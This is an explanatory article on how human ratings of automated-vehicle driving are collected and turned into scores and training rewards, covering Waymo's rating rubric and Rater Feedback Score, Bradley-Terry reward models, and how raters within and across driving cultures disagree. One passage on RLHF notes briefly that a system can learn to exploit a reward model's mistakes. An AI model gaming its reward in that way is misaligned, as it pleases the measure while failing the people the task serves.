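# Human Ratings of Driving Quality and the Disagreement Between Driving Cultures

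## What are driving quality judgments, and what is a driving culture?

A driving quality judgment is a person's opinion of how well a vehicle drove in a particular situation. Companies and researchers working on automated vehicles collect thousands of these opinions. They show people a car handling a traffic situation, ask how good the driving was or which of two attempts was better, and use the answers to test or train driving software. The people who answer are called raters, and the group they are drawn from, such as licensed drivers in one country, is the rater population. Driving customs differ from place to place, so raters in one country may give a developer a different idea of good driving than raters elsewhere would.

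A maneuver is a short piece of driving with one purpose, such as overtaking, yielding or merging. For example, a car at the end of an on-ramp may need to merge into dense, slow traffic with no comfortably long gap. It can push into a short gap and count on the driver behind to brake. It can creep toward the lane with its indicator on until somebody leaves room. Or it can wait for a gap that requires nobody to slow down, which may take a while. Any of these can end without a collision, and whether pushing in breaks the law depends on how short the gap is and who has priority there. The options differ mostly in whom they inconvenience. Pushing in makes the driver behind brake, waiting holds up the queue on the ramp, and creeping inconveniences both a little while leaving everyone unsure for a few seconds what the car will do.

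### Why developers ask people

People can disagree about how well a car drives even when it obeys the law and hits nothing. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran into this problem in San Francisco. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, explained in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. Not everyone saw the change as an improvement. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview on the same subject, opened by mentioning abrupt lane shifts, illegal U-turns and risky maneuvers. An illegal U-turn is clearly a fault, but sensible drivers can disagree about how abruptly a car may change lanes.

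Developers could avoid asking people for ratings by having the software copy human drivers. The software is then usually scored by average displacement error, which is the distance between where it would have put the car and where the human driver actually was, averaged over every moment of the drive. But a log of real driving contains only one drive per scene. If the driver on the ramp happened to wait, software that creeps forward gets a poor score whether it does so skilfully or nearly hits someone.

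In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how many acceptable drives one log leaves out. They bent and stretched recorded drives in software, simulated each variant against the logged traffic, and kept those that passed checks such as avoiding collisions, comfort and staying on the road. Across 95,998 scenes they kept 2.61 million variants, about 27 per scene, with a limit of 32 per scene. This overstates the number of real choices, because two variants could count as different when they were only a quarter of a metre apart on average. The scoring was also done by a program. Still, one recorded drive is clearly a small sample of what would have been acceptable.

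Distance error is also a poor guide to what raters think. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared distance error with a score based on trajectories that raters had marked out of ten. Across 19 systems on a public Waymo leaderboard, the two measures were only mildly correlated. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a rater-based score well below most of the others, while HMVLM had a large distance error but a high rater-based score.

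The remaining alternative is to write down the rules of good driving and have a program add up the violations. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one widely used score of this kind on trained human drivers, who should have scored near the maximum of 1. They averaged 0.90 to 0.92, losing points partly on lane keeping and progress because they would move slightly out of lane to pass a stopped vehicle or wait where waiting was sensible. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by selecting stretches of human driving that scored badly under the rules and asking annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators judged only 15.3 percent of the 33,577 two-second clips to be failures. The rules had marked down a lot of acceptable driving, which is the best argument for using human raters.

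### From opinions to a number

Raters usually judge a trajectory, which is the path of a vehicle over time, so following the same line at half the speed is a different trajectory. Rao and colleagues, for instance, describe a trajectory as eight positions and headings half a second apart, covering four seconds of driving.

In absolute rating, a rater judges each trajectory on its own, either on a scale from 0 to 10 or by answering yes or no to whether it was reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two trajectories and says which is better. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), a project of the automated-vehicle company Motional, showed people two videos of a car going through the same traffic scene and asked them to pick the more reasonable driving.

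Marks need a shared scale, and raters may not have one, since what one person calls a 7 another calls a 5. Song and colleagues chose pairs because there is no widely accepted rubric for grading something like a small lane departure around a stopped vehicle. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey mainly about language models, also point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The same is surely true of the ramp. Most drivers could say which of two merges they would rather sit through, but hardly any could specify the ideal merge as eight points half a second apart. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either option is, so the winner may only be the less bad of two bad merges.

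Raters compare only some pairs of trajectories, and a car on the road will face choices they never judged. Developers therefore train a reward model, a program that scores the quality of any trajectory with a single number, and adjust it until its scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this procedure, known as RLHF, for language models in three steps: start with a system that can already do the task to some degree, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then train the system to score well under the reward model. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the original system, because the system can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

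*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies this method to driving. Its reward model scores each action the car takes, and the sum of these scores is the trajectory's score. In every application, the system maximizes a learned objective, which is derived from data rather than written by an engineer.

The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every option a score r and takes the probability that a rater prefers option a to option b to be

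P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Suppose creeping forward has a score of 1.5 and waiting has a score of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The difference is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)) of raters, or about 73 in 100, will choose creeping. If the scores were equal, it would predict an even split. Training reverses this calculation. If 73 of 100 raters chose creeping, the developer looks for scores about one point apart.

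The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a 1.5 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense. The model also assumes that these differences add up. Creeping scores one point above waiting, so if a third option scores one point below waiting, it scores two points below creeping. The model then predicts that raters will prefer creeping to the third option about 88 times in 100, regardless of how raters shown that pair would actually choose.

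A 73 to 27 split can arise in different ways, though. All 100 raters may have found it a close call, and some would answer differently tomorrow. Or 73 may have been certain of one answer and the other 27 equally certain of the opposite. The formula gives the same one-point difference in both cases.

### What counts as a driving culture

Where raters learned to drive might divide them into two camps, each confident in its judgment. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) define driving culture as an "informal, conventional, collective behavioral pattern exhibited by drivers within their local driving community". Drivers often follow it without noticing. For example, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* that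 two quick flashes of a car's lights mean thank you in Hungary but are usually a warning in the United Kingdom. They drew partly on blogs, so any single entry in their lists may be wrong, but many people who have rented a car abroad will recognize this kind of difference.

Lu and colleagues describe driving culture as going beyond traffic regulations and sometimes against them. When a car merges from a ramp, the law determines who has priority, but whether drivers in the main lane leave room anyway depends on custom. Road layout is also separate from culture, since a very short ramp leads to hasty merging whoever is driving. They exclude regulations, signs and infrastructure from their study, but acknowledge that other researchers count these as part of driving culture and that no definition is generally accepted. These factors are harder to separate in data than in a definition, because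 motorway speeds reflect the speed limit and congestion as well as local habit.

A driving culture is different from an individual's driving style. It consists of what most drivers in a place do and expect. Every place has timid and pushy drivers, so one pushy driver is not evidence about the culture. Lu and colleagues sorted the drivers in their data by speed and acceleration into conservative, moderate and aggressive groups of equal size, so each country has an aggressive third by construction. A driving culture also need not follow national borders and can vary between regions and cities, so "country" is a convenient but crude label.

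This definition covers what drivers do, but raters report what they think is good. Someone may squeeze into short gaps every morning and still mark down a self-driving car for doing the same, or may put up with local habits they dislike. Evidence that people in two countries drive differently therefore does not by itself show that they would rank the same maneuvers differently.

### Four reasons why two raters may differ

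Suppose one rater prefers the car that pushes in and another prefers the car that waits. One possible explanation is that one of them was tired, misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of disagreement "noise" and distinguishes it from disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience. Random slips tend to cancel out as more people answer, and a researcher can detect them by giving the same rater the same pair twice. It would be a mistake to attribute most disagreement to them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of preferences between language-model answers, which found that over 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. Driving videos may well be different, but this result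 does not support dismissing a rater just for disagreeing with the others.

The two raters may also have perceived the scene differently, for example if one saw the car behind brake hard and the other missed it. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that their computer-generated videos did not always make clear whether a collision had happened, and that speed and comfort are difficult to judge from a simulation. The two raters might have agreed at once if they had been sitting in the car. Better videos help with this problem, but more raters may not if the video misleads them all in the same direction.

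Two raters may also disagree because they have different hazard thresholds, even if they saw the same thing. A hazard threshold is the level of danger at which a person calls a situation hazardous. For example, both raters may estimate a gap at a second and a half, but only one finds it alarming.

Finally, the two raters may hold different norms about what drivers owe each other. Both think the gap was short but safe enough. One believes a merging driver shouldn't make anyone brake, while the other believes drivers should take turns and that waiting at the end of the ramp is rude to everyone behind. Neither has made a mistake, and better video would not resolve their disagreement.

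The wording of the question affects how much these differences can influence ratings. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where the instructions do not determine an answer, from subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's own values. The question "Which driving is more reasonable?" has a good deal of both, and raters have to supply their own threshold and norms, which they do without stating them.

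*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out a model of human labeling that separates what a rater believes the right answer to be from how reliably the rater expresses that belief. With repeated answers, a researcher could use such a model to separate noise from perception, threshold and norms, but those three would still be combined under "belief". Separating them would require further questions, such as how long the gap was, how dangerous it was, and who should have given way. A driving culture could plausibly influence ratings through norms or thresholds, and perhaps through perception as well, if people used to dense traffic watch for different things. Carelessness can also differ between two groups, for instance when one works under more time pressure, and this would look like a cultural difference to anyone who compared only the final choices.

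Developers often remove hard cases from their benchmarks. Song and colleagues discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Sun and colleagues reused that material and dropped further pairs that had no clear preference. This makes a benchmark cleaner, but it removes the pairs where a difference in norms would be easiest to see.

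## How do human ratings become a score or a training target?

Waymo deliberately collected hard cases for a dataset that tests end-to-end driving systems, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. The dataset, which Xu and colleagues described in October 2025, contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each. Raters scored possible paths for the car in these scenes, and a formula uses those scores to grade any system that a researcher submits.

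Xu and colleagues found the segments by automatically searching Waymo's driving logs for situations such as construction closures, cyclists losing control and animals on the road. In one batch of 6.39 million miles, the search flagged 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of what it found. The resulting data are mostly emergencies and oddities. Lane changes and on-ramp maneuvers, where local custom probably matters more, make up less of the data, at 10.3 percent and 1.7 percent.

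The dataset has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for the final test. Waymo released human ratings for the validation segments only, so outside researchers have 479 rated scenes to work with. It keeps the test ratings hidden and uses them to rank submissions.

### Choosing three trajectories

Suppose one of the segments shows the car near the end of the on-ramp, with no comfortable gap in the main lane. A labeler watches the whole segment, decides what the car should do, and picks the critical moment, the frame where the car has to decide. The instructions call for the earliest frame where the cameras show the problem, but also for one where the car has already begun to respond. The labeler then writes down the reason for choosing that frame. Opinion already matters at this step, because someone who thinks the car should wait may pick a different frame from someone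 who thinks it should go.

A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories covering the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and draws a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. A rater chooses three trajectories from this sample. At least one must be good driving, while the other two should do something different and may be worse. Raters cannot score a maneuver that the model never proposed. If no trajectory in the sample creeps toward the lane, a system that creeps will have no rated trajectory to match, even if it creeps skilfully.

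Raters judge the three trajectories in a tool that shows the camera images, the map and the other road users. They can step through time and see where each trajectory would have put the car relative to the recorded traffic. This could be a problem for merges, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the trajectory. If the real car waited, the driver behind had no reason to slow down and carried straight on in the recording. A trajectory that merges ahead of that driver may then look like a near miss, even where the driver would have made room. Raters can allow for this only by guessing how the driver would have reacted, and their guess probably depends on the drivers they are used to.

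### Ten points, minus faults

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. A rater takes off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time. Safety faults include collisions and near misses. A rater takes off 1 point for braking that is unnecessary, sudden or too cautious, and 1 point for inefficiency, which covers hesitation, needless lane changes and overreaction to road users who are far away or irrelevant. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when several faults occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for safe and feasible driving, and the best trajectory in every scene scores at least 6.

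This is much more specific than asking for a mark out of ten, and it probably makes raters more consistent. It also settles some value judgments before rating begins. A trajectory with one near miss scores 8, and so does one that brakes needlessly and hesitates, unless the rater uses the discretionary deduction. Waymo chose these weights. Another company could reasonably decide that a near miss is five times as bad as a hesitation, and its raters could then rank the same videos differently even if they noticed the same faults.

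The rubric leaves other questions to the rater's own hazard threshold and norms, such as how short a gap makes a merge a near miss and whether braking was "unnecessary". Even ratings of legality can vary, because the law differs between places and raters have to decide whether to penalize a small violation that everybody around them commits.

The rating form has no separate item for courtesy, so a rater who thinks pushing in was safe and legal but rude has no obvious place to record the rudeness. The rater can ignore it or stretch "unsafe" to cover it, and the final score won't show which the rater did.

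### From three marks to one score

A system under test will almost never propose exactly one of the three scored trajectories, so the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) measures how close it came to a trajectory that raters liked. It compares positions three and five seconds into the future. Each scored trajectory is surrounded by a trust region, a rectangle within which a prediction counts as a match.

At full size, the region allows an error of 4.0 m lengthwise and 1.0 m sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at five seconds. It shrinks at low speeds, where a few metres matter more. If v is the starting speed of the scored trajectory in metres per second, the formula multiplies these thresholds by

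scale(v) = 0.5 if v is below 1.4

scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4) if v is at least 1.4 but below 11

scale(v) = 1 if v is 11 or more

Next, the formula divides the lengthwise error by the lengthwise threshold and the sideways error by the sideways threshold, and keeps the larger ratio, m. If raters gave the trajectory a score of s, the prediction earns

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Inside the region, m is at most 1, so the prediction gets the full score, s. Outside it, the score decays exponentially, and a prediction at twice the permitted distance gets a tenth of s. The formula calculates this for all three scored trajectories, takes the highest result at three seconds and the highest at five seconds, and averages the two. If the average is below 4, the system gets 4.

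For a merge that starts at 6.2 m/s (about 22 km/h), the scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8/9.6 = 0.75, so the lengthwise thresholds are 3.0 m at three seconds and 5.4 m at five. Suppose a system's prediction is closest to a trajectory with a score of 10 and has only small sideways errors. At three seconds it is 3.9 m off lengthwise, so m is 3.9/3.0 = 1.3 and it scores 10 × 0.1^0.3, or about 5.0. At five seconds it is 5.4 m off, exactly at the threshold, and scores 10. Its average is about 7.5. If it had been 0.9 m closer at three seconds, its average would have been 10.

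The formula is much less sensitive inside the region. A car that follows the 10-point merge half a second late is about 3.1 m behind at this speed, and still earns about 9.6. On a busy ramp, half a second can determine whether the driver behind barely notices the merge or has to brake. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules page for its 2025 competition on this dataset, explains that the lengthwise threshold is four times that of an older metric because cameras measure depth poorly. That allowance is sensible, but it makes the score less sensitive to timing, which is largely how merging styles differ.

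The rules page also describes a slightly different calculation from Xu and colleagues'. It matches a prediction to the closest scored trajectory, while they take the highest result. If a prediction falls within the regions of both a 6 and a 10 but lies closer to the 6, it gets 6 under Waymo's rules page and 10 under their formula. The rules page also applies the floor of 4 only outside the trust regions. Read literally, this means that a prediction matching a trajectory with a score of 2 gets 2, while one that matches no trajectory gets at least 4. Researchers who compare RFS figures from different projects should check which version each project used.

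A system's overall score is the average over eleven types of scene, such as construction, cyclists and intersections.

### Checking the score against simulation

Xu and colleagues tested RFS in Waymax, a traffic simulator. They made a simulated car follow each rated trajectory while other road users reacted to it, and recorded collisions, departures from the road, progress and similar outcomes. The trajectory with the best RFS also had the best simulated outcomes 82 percent of the time, compared with only 51 percent for the trajectory with the best distance error.

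This is good evidence that the raters' marks measure something real, and do so better than distance error does. But collisions, leaving the road and driving the wrong way are faults in any country. The simulator doesn't measure whether a merge was rude or braking was needless by local standards, so two rater populations could both do well on this test and still disagree about the ramp.

Xu and colleagues also made changes that should improve a simple driving model. Its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained it on the dataset, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when it could generate several answers per scene. The gains are small, but it is reassuring that the score rose with each change, as expected.

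### Training on the score

Developers soon used RFS as a training target as well as a test. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) first trained a general image-and-text model to predict trajectories on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's unusual scenes. It then trained the model further on the 479 rated scenes. For each scene, the model proposed eight trajectories, the RFS formula scored them, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. This raised the model's score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99 and put it first on the 2025 competition leaderboard.

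Unlike the usual RLHF procedure, this method uses the formula as the reward instead of a reward model. This makes it simple and leaves no reward model to exploit. But the formula can only score a trajectory in a scene where raters have already rated three other trajectories. A few hundred scenes must therefore represent everything the raters consider good driving, and any quirk in their ratings directly affects the training.

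Xu and colleagues compare Poutine with AutoVLA, a similar system whose developers used distance error as the reward. AutoVLA gained less from this stage of training, and Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reward. But the two systems also differed in their training data and prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it changes the rewards within one system. Its model first states a decision in words, such as accelerating or changing lanes, and then produces a trajectory. The model scored 7.893 before training with rewards and 8.009 after training with RFS as the only reward, but the share of trajectories that matched its stated decisions fell from 91.3 to 88.5 percent. Adding rewards for stating the right decision and following it raised that share to 98.8 percent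 and the score to 8.060. A larger version of the model scored 8.079.

That was the best published result until October 2026, when Seo and Joa (2026) reported 8.135 in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. They used an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Without changing the model, they trained a small controller on 120 of the rated scenes to adjust how strongly the written reasoning influences the path. Another system, *SWIFT* (2026), scored 8.005 in November. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard still accepts submissions.

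The ten best earlier methods that Seo and Joa list have similar scores, all between 7.84 and 8.079. These are also close to the score of the recorded drives, which Rowe and colleagues put at 8.13 on the validation scenes. Seo and Joa's unmodified model scored 8.24 on 358 of those scenes. This doesn't show that the software drives better than whoever was in control of the car, because a prediction only has to end up near a highly rated trajectory for five seconds, and the system never has to deal with what happens next.

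Gains on the public scenes may also fail to carry over to the hidden test. *SWIFT* reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of a system called SimWAM by 0.30 on the public validation scenes but by only 0.07 on the hidden test. Such a gap would be likely if training had partly fitted the marks for particular scenes.

Rowe and colleagues trained one version of Poutine only on driving from Japan, where cars keep to the left, and it scored 7.74 on Waymo's validation scenes. A version trained only on Waymo's driving scored 7.95, one trained on both scored 8.12, and the original general model scored 5.59. A model can evidently learn most of what earns a high RFS from Japanese driving. The gap of 0.21 between the Japan-only and Waymo-only versions might reflect driving customs, but the Japanese data also came from ordinary traffic and different cameras. Every version was scored against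 the same set of ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether Japanese raters would have given the same marks.

### One merge, two groups of raters

In a hypothetical case, two groups of careful raters apply Waymo's rubric to the merge at 6.2 m/s. They watch the same videos and agree on the length of the gap.

| Trajectory | Score from group A | Score from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Push into the short gap | 10 (no faults) | 6 (safety −2, legality −2) |
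| Wait for a long gap | 8 (needless braking −1, inefficiency −1) | 10 (no faults) |

Suppose group A comes from a place where drivers expect merging cars to push in and routinely make room for them, while group B regards the same gap as a near miss and a failure to yield. A system predicts that the car will push in, and its predicted path falls well inside the trust region of the rated trajectory that pushes in and far from the one that waits. The prediction scores 10 under group A's ratings and 6 under group B's. The formula is the same and both groups applied the rubric correctly, so the scores differ only because the groups rated the same driving differently.

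The effect on training is more serious. Suppose a model proposes eight trajectories for this scene, four that push in and four that wait. Group A's marks average 9 and pushing in scores above that, so training makes the model more likely to push in. Group B's marks average 8 and waiting scores above that, so training makes the model more likely to wait.

Even rare disagreements of this kind could change a leaderboard's ranking when the gaps between systems are small. Two systems might earn equal scores everywhere except at on-ramps, where one always pushes in and the other always waits. If such merges made up 1.7 percent of the test, the share of on-ramp maneuvers in the dataset, and every scene counted equally, the pushy system would lead by 0.034 points with group A's ratings and trail by 0.068 with group B's. The best two published methods are 0.056 points apart. Most on-ramp scenes surely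 wouldn't divide raters this sharply, so these differences are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

### Who the raters were

Outsiders can't tell which of these groups Waymo's raters resemble. Xu and colleagues call the raters trained and expert, but do not disclose where they live, how many there were, how many scored each trajectory or how often they agreed. Each trajectory in the public data has only one score, so if several people rated it, readers can't see whether they disagreed. Three cities supply most of the segments and others appear only in the test set, but the paper replaces their names with letters, so readers can't match any of them to local driving habits.

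The raters' training makes the missing agreement figures harder to guess. Trained raters probably agree with each other more than members of the public, such as those who compared videos for Helou and colleagues. But some of that agreement would come from following the same instructions, and that part would not show that drivers in general share the judgment.

Other projects disclose more about their raters but have very few of them. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities, and lists "regional norms" among the influences on driving preferences. Five professional annotators took part, but despite the paper's title, the training reward did not come from their ratings. Li and colleagues used records of human drivers taking over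 from the software to identify situations where driving style matters, and assembled 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving. The reward was higher the closer a proposed trajectory came to the recorded aggressive one. Human opinion influenced training through the choice of clips, while the reward was based on distance error, the kind of measure RFS was meant to improve on.

The five annotators judged the finished models. For 199 clips where the original model had clearly missed the intended style, they compared pairs of trajectories without knowing which model produced each, and chose the one that fitted the style better or called a tie. The model trained with this reward did at least as well as the original in 75.2 percent of cases, compared with 65.3 percent for a model that only learned to imitate the aggressive clips. Li and colleagues averaged the five annotators' scores to reduce individual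 bias, but this also hides how much the annotators disagreed. Because the annotators judged which trajectory was more aggressive in the intended way, their choices don't show whether they liked either one.

*The Ethical Decision Head* trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, using comparisons from only two people. Both came from a college population and had no formal training in ethics. They compared trajectories in scenarios where a collision was unavoidable and the car could only stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Judging these scenarios is very different from judging a merge, but the paper shows how much influence a tiny group can have, because the learned reward made up 70 percent of the training signal. Fixed safety rules supplied the rest.

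The system chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5 percent of test scenarios with the two raters' feedback, and in 90.3 percent without it. According to the paper, the rate was lower with feedback because the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to actively redirecting harm, and the system learned this preference accurately.

A dislike of redirecting harm may not explain this result, because it should apply in both directions. The system trained on feedback sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios. The paper reports that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the preferences, which would explain the lopsided result more simply. With only two raters, the experiment cannot distinguish a moral conviction from chance, and the paper limits its findings about human preferences to these two people.

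## How much do raters from one driving population disagree?

Drivers from the same part of the world often disagree about which of two drives is better. If raters from two countries disagree on a quarter of the merges they watch, that is weak evidence of a cultural difference unless raters from the same country disagree less often. The best public evidence on this baseline is still Reasonable Crowd, a dataset that Helou and colleagues released in 2021.

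They built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator and sent a car through each in several ways, for a total of 576 drives. From these they made 1,682 pairs, each showing two drives through the same scenario. Sixty-five annotators from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, picked the more reasonable drive in the pairs they saw. The annotators made 40,560 judgments, or about 24 per pair. Each annotator had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, according to a questionnaire about travel habits. They also needed a good record on earlier tasks and had to pass a test of easy pairs.

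These annotators are only loosely one driving population, because North America contains many local driving cultures. Helou and colleagues do not break the votes down by where the annotators had driven. There were also few annotators, who made over 600 judgments each on average.

The scenes were simple, with sunny weather, two small maps and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The average drive broke four of the 14 rules that the researchers checked, only about 4 percent of drives broke none, and about 14 percent of the pairs included a collision. Helou and colleagues deliberately mixed easy and difficult comparisons, so the disagreement they found depends partly on the pairs they chose. Raters might disagree more or less about ordinary driving by a competent robotaxi.

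### Measuring agreement

If n1 annotators prefer one drive and n2 prefer the other, their agreement is

a = |n1 − n2| / (n1 + n2)

The value of a ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. In one example, 10 of 14 annotators chose the same video, so a = |10 − 4| / 14, or about 0.43. The majority's share of the vote is (1 + a)/2, which is easier to interpret than a.

| Agreement (a) | Size of the majority | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
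|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 10.7% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 8.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 19.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 15.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 45.4% |

In nearly half of the pairs, more than 90 percent of annotators made the same choice. In 326 pairs, or about 19 percent, no more than 70 percent did.

Some of the smaller majorities are probably due to chance. If North American drivers as a whole were evenly split on a pair, a random group of 14 would still vote 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18 percent of the time. The table therefore probably understates how many pairs would split the wider population evenly.

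The same figures give a rough estimate of how often two individual raters disagree. On a pair with a 10 to 4 split, two annotators picked at random would make different choices 44 percent of the time. Repeating this calculation with the midpoint of each band in the table gives about 25 percent for the whole dataset. The true figure could be from about 18 to 31 percent, depending on where the pairs fall within their bands. It would therefore not be unusual for an American and a foreign rater to disagree a quarter of the time on these videos.

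This baseline includes mistakes as well as real differences of opinion. Helou and colleagues acknowledge the annotations can be noisy even with the entry requirements, and they do not report how often the same person gave the same answer twice.

### What the annotators disagreed about

In one disputed pair, a car met pedestrians at a crosswalk, and 13 of 20 annotators preferred the same drive. The researchers had no rule about yielding at a crosswalk and concluded from such pairs that they needed one. In another pair, the car had to pass closer to the vehicles on its right or to those on its left. Eleven of 14 annotators preferred the drive that left more room on the left, though neither choice looks like a mistake.

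A third pair is harder to explain as a difference of opinion. In one drive the car hit another vehicle, and in the other it hit a pedestrian. Twenty-nine of 34 annotators chose the drive with the vehicle collision, and five chose the one with the pedestrian collision. Some of the five may have chosen it deliberately, but the simpler explanation is that they didn't see what had happened, because the videos did not always show collisions clearly.

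Video can convey large differences in speed. When one car slowly passed a pedestrian on the road and another passed much faster but left more room, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slower car. Comfort and smaller differences in speed are harder to judge on a screen, and Song and colleagues left one comfort measure out of their analysis partly for that reason. This is a particular problem for merges, where much of the difference between two drives may be in how hard someone brakes.

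All 14 annotators agreed on some pairs. In one, they preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed very close to a vehicle on its right. In another, they preferred a car that drove fairly close to a pedestrian who was off the road to one that changed lanes to leave more space. Helou and colleagues inferred that the annotators found the lane change too cautious, though the annotators gave no reasons. Pairs like these would be especially useful for comparing countries, because if half the raters elsewhere chose the other drive, a few careless clicks would be unlikely to explain the difference.

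### One label for each pair

To train and test models, Helou and colleagues reduced all these votes to one label per pair. They used the Bradley-Terry model to give every drive a score and labeled the drive with the higher score as more reasonable. A pair's label can occasionally contradict the majority vote on that pair, because each score also has to fit the drive's other comparisons.

Among annotators who had judged at least ten different pairs, the median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1 percent of the time. This figure slightly overstates agreement because the annotators' own votes helped determine the labels. The disagreements, about 16 percent, were not necessarily mistakes, since being in the minority on a 13 to 7 vote is weak evidence of a mistake.

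The researchers compared the labels with a rulebook of 14 driving rules with an order of priority, which a handful of experts had written without seeing the votes. Under the rulebook, the better drive is the one whose most serious violation has the lower priority. On the 1,564 pairs that the rulebook could compare, it matched 78.9 percent of the labels, which is within about five percentage points of the median annotator. It could not rank the other 118 pairs, mostly because it does not rank closeness on the left against closeness on the right.

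However, no system that gives one answer per pair could agree with all the annotators. The midpoints in the table give an average majority of about 83 percent, so a model that predicted the majority on every pair would still contradict about one judgment in six.

A single label also treats a 13 to 7 vote like a 14 to 0 vote. A model loses as much accuracy for choosing the drive that seven raters preferred as for choosing one that nobody preferred. The best model that Helou and colleagues discuss in detail is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It matched 93.3 percent of the labels where raters agreed most but only 60.9 percent where they agreed least. Its overall accuracy of 82.3 percent therefore depends heavily on how many close votes the dataset contains, and removing those votes would raise that figure without any change to the model.

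The random forest was generally less confident about pairs that had divided the annotators, although it was trained only on the single labels. The correlation between its confidence and their agreement was 0.73. But its confidence doesn't show who disagreed, which matters more for a study of driving cultures than how many did. If the seven people in the minority on the crosswalk pair had all learned to drive in the same city, neither the label nor the model's confidence would reveal it.

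### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent projects add little to this baseline. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) comes closest. Three people rated each activation of an automatic emergency braking system, and they agreed unanimously on more than two-thirds of the activations. This is similar to the Reasonable Crowd, where three randomly chosen annotators would have been unanimous on roughly 62 percent of pairs, although the questions and rating scales differed. The braking system's raters saw only boxes moving on an overhead map, without camera views, and the paper suggests that this contributed to their disagreement.

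How much raters agree depends greatly on the question. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labeled road scenes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.927 for whether there was a stop sign, 0.688 for traffic density, and 0.325 for visibility. The two people weren't rating the driving, but raters who disagree about how far a driver could see would probably also disagree about how fast the driver should have approached an intersection.

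Judgments of distance can be similarly uncertain. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for identifying driving styles, includes a human check of 240 labels that software assigned to driving clips. Human judgment matched 93 percent of the labels overall, but only 84 percent of those for leaving a large gap to the car ahead, even after five clips marked as unsure were excluded. These figures compare a person with a program, so they do not measure disagreement between people. Still, a rater judging a car at the end of a ramp also has to decide how much room counts as a lot.

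People also differ more on some aspects of driving than on others. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) estimated what mattered to individual users from their choices between simulated drives. The users differed widely in how much they cared about staying in the center of the lane and away from the edge of the road, but had very similar preferences about speed and avoiding collisions. The simulation was simple, so the agreement about speed may not hold in real traffic.

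He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected by far the most ratings. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, they showed motorway videos, including merges, to 2,164 people, who rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. Each of the 105 events had 200 to 300 raters, about ten times as many as a typical Reasonable Crowd pair. The researchers used the 141,628 ratings to infer how perceived risk rises and falls during each event. The single curve for each event describes the group and does not show how much its members differ, but ratings on this scale would be well suited to measuring how widely hazard thresholds vary within a population.

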